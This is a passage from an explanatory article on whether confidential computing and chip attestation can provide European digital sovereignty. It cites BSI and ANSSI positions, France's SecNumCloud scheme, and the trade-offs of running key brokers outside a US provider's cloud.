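This matters to European governments because some companies promote confidential computing as a way to use American clouds without depending on American companies. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, from Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), lists semiconductors among the dependencies that Europe needs to reduce. *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026), co-written by Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), presents digital sovereignty as decisive for who can actively shape technology. A customer who can check a foreign chip's signature but can't inspect or replace the chip gains some security but little power to shape the technology.

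Sardar and colleagues report that Carina Hilt, a spokesperson for the BSI, told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty." Hilt added that it doesn't remove dependence on other services, such as identity and key management. Sardar and colleagues present this as support for their findings on attested TLS, but Hilt's remarks concern dependence on suppliers and would be just as true if every attested TLS connection worked perfectly.

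French rules show that legal protection for a cloud service does not guarantee technical protection. Techzine describes SecNumCloud, France's certification for cloud services, as having nearly 1,200 technical requirements designed to shield operators from American law. ANSSI, which runs the scheme, says that confidential computing alone is not enough to meet the requirements in the section it cites. But a European operator that meets every SecNumCloud requirement may still buy its processors from Intel or AMD.

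Customers can do more about the other dependence that Hilt mentioned, for example by running the key broker outside the provider's cloud. ANSSI warns that this makes outages more likely, because the service then fails if the cloud, the broker or the connection between them fails. For a hospital's patient records, that added risk may be acceptable. To replace the chip maker, the hospital would need a processor of comparable speed with its own attestation system, from a maker it has better reason to trust.
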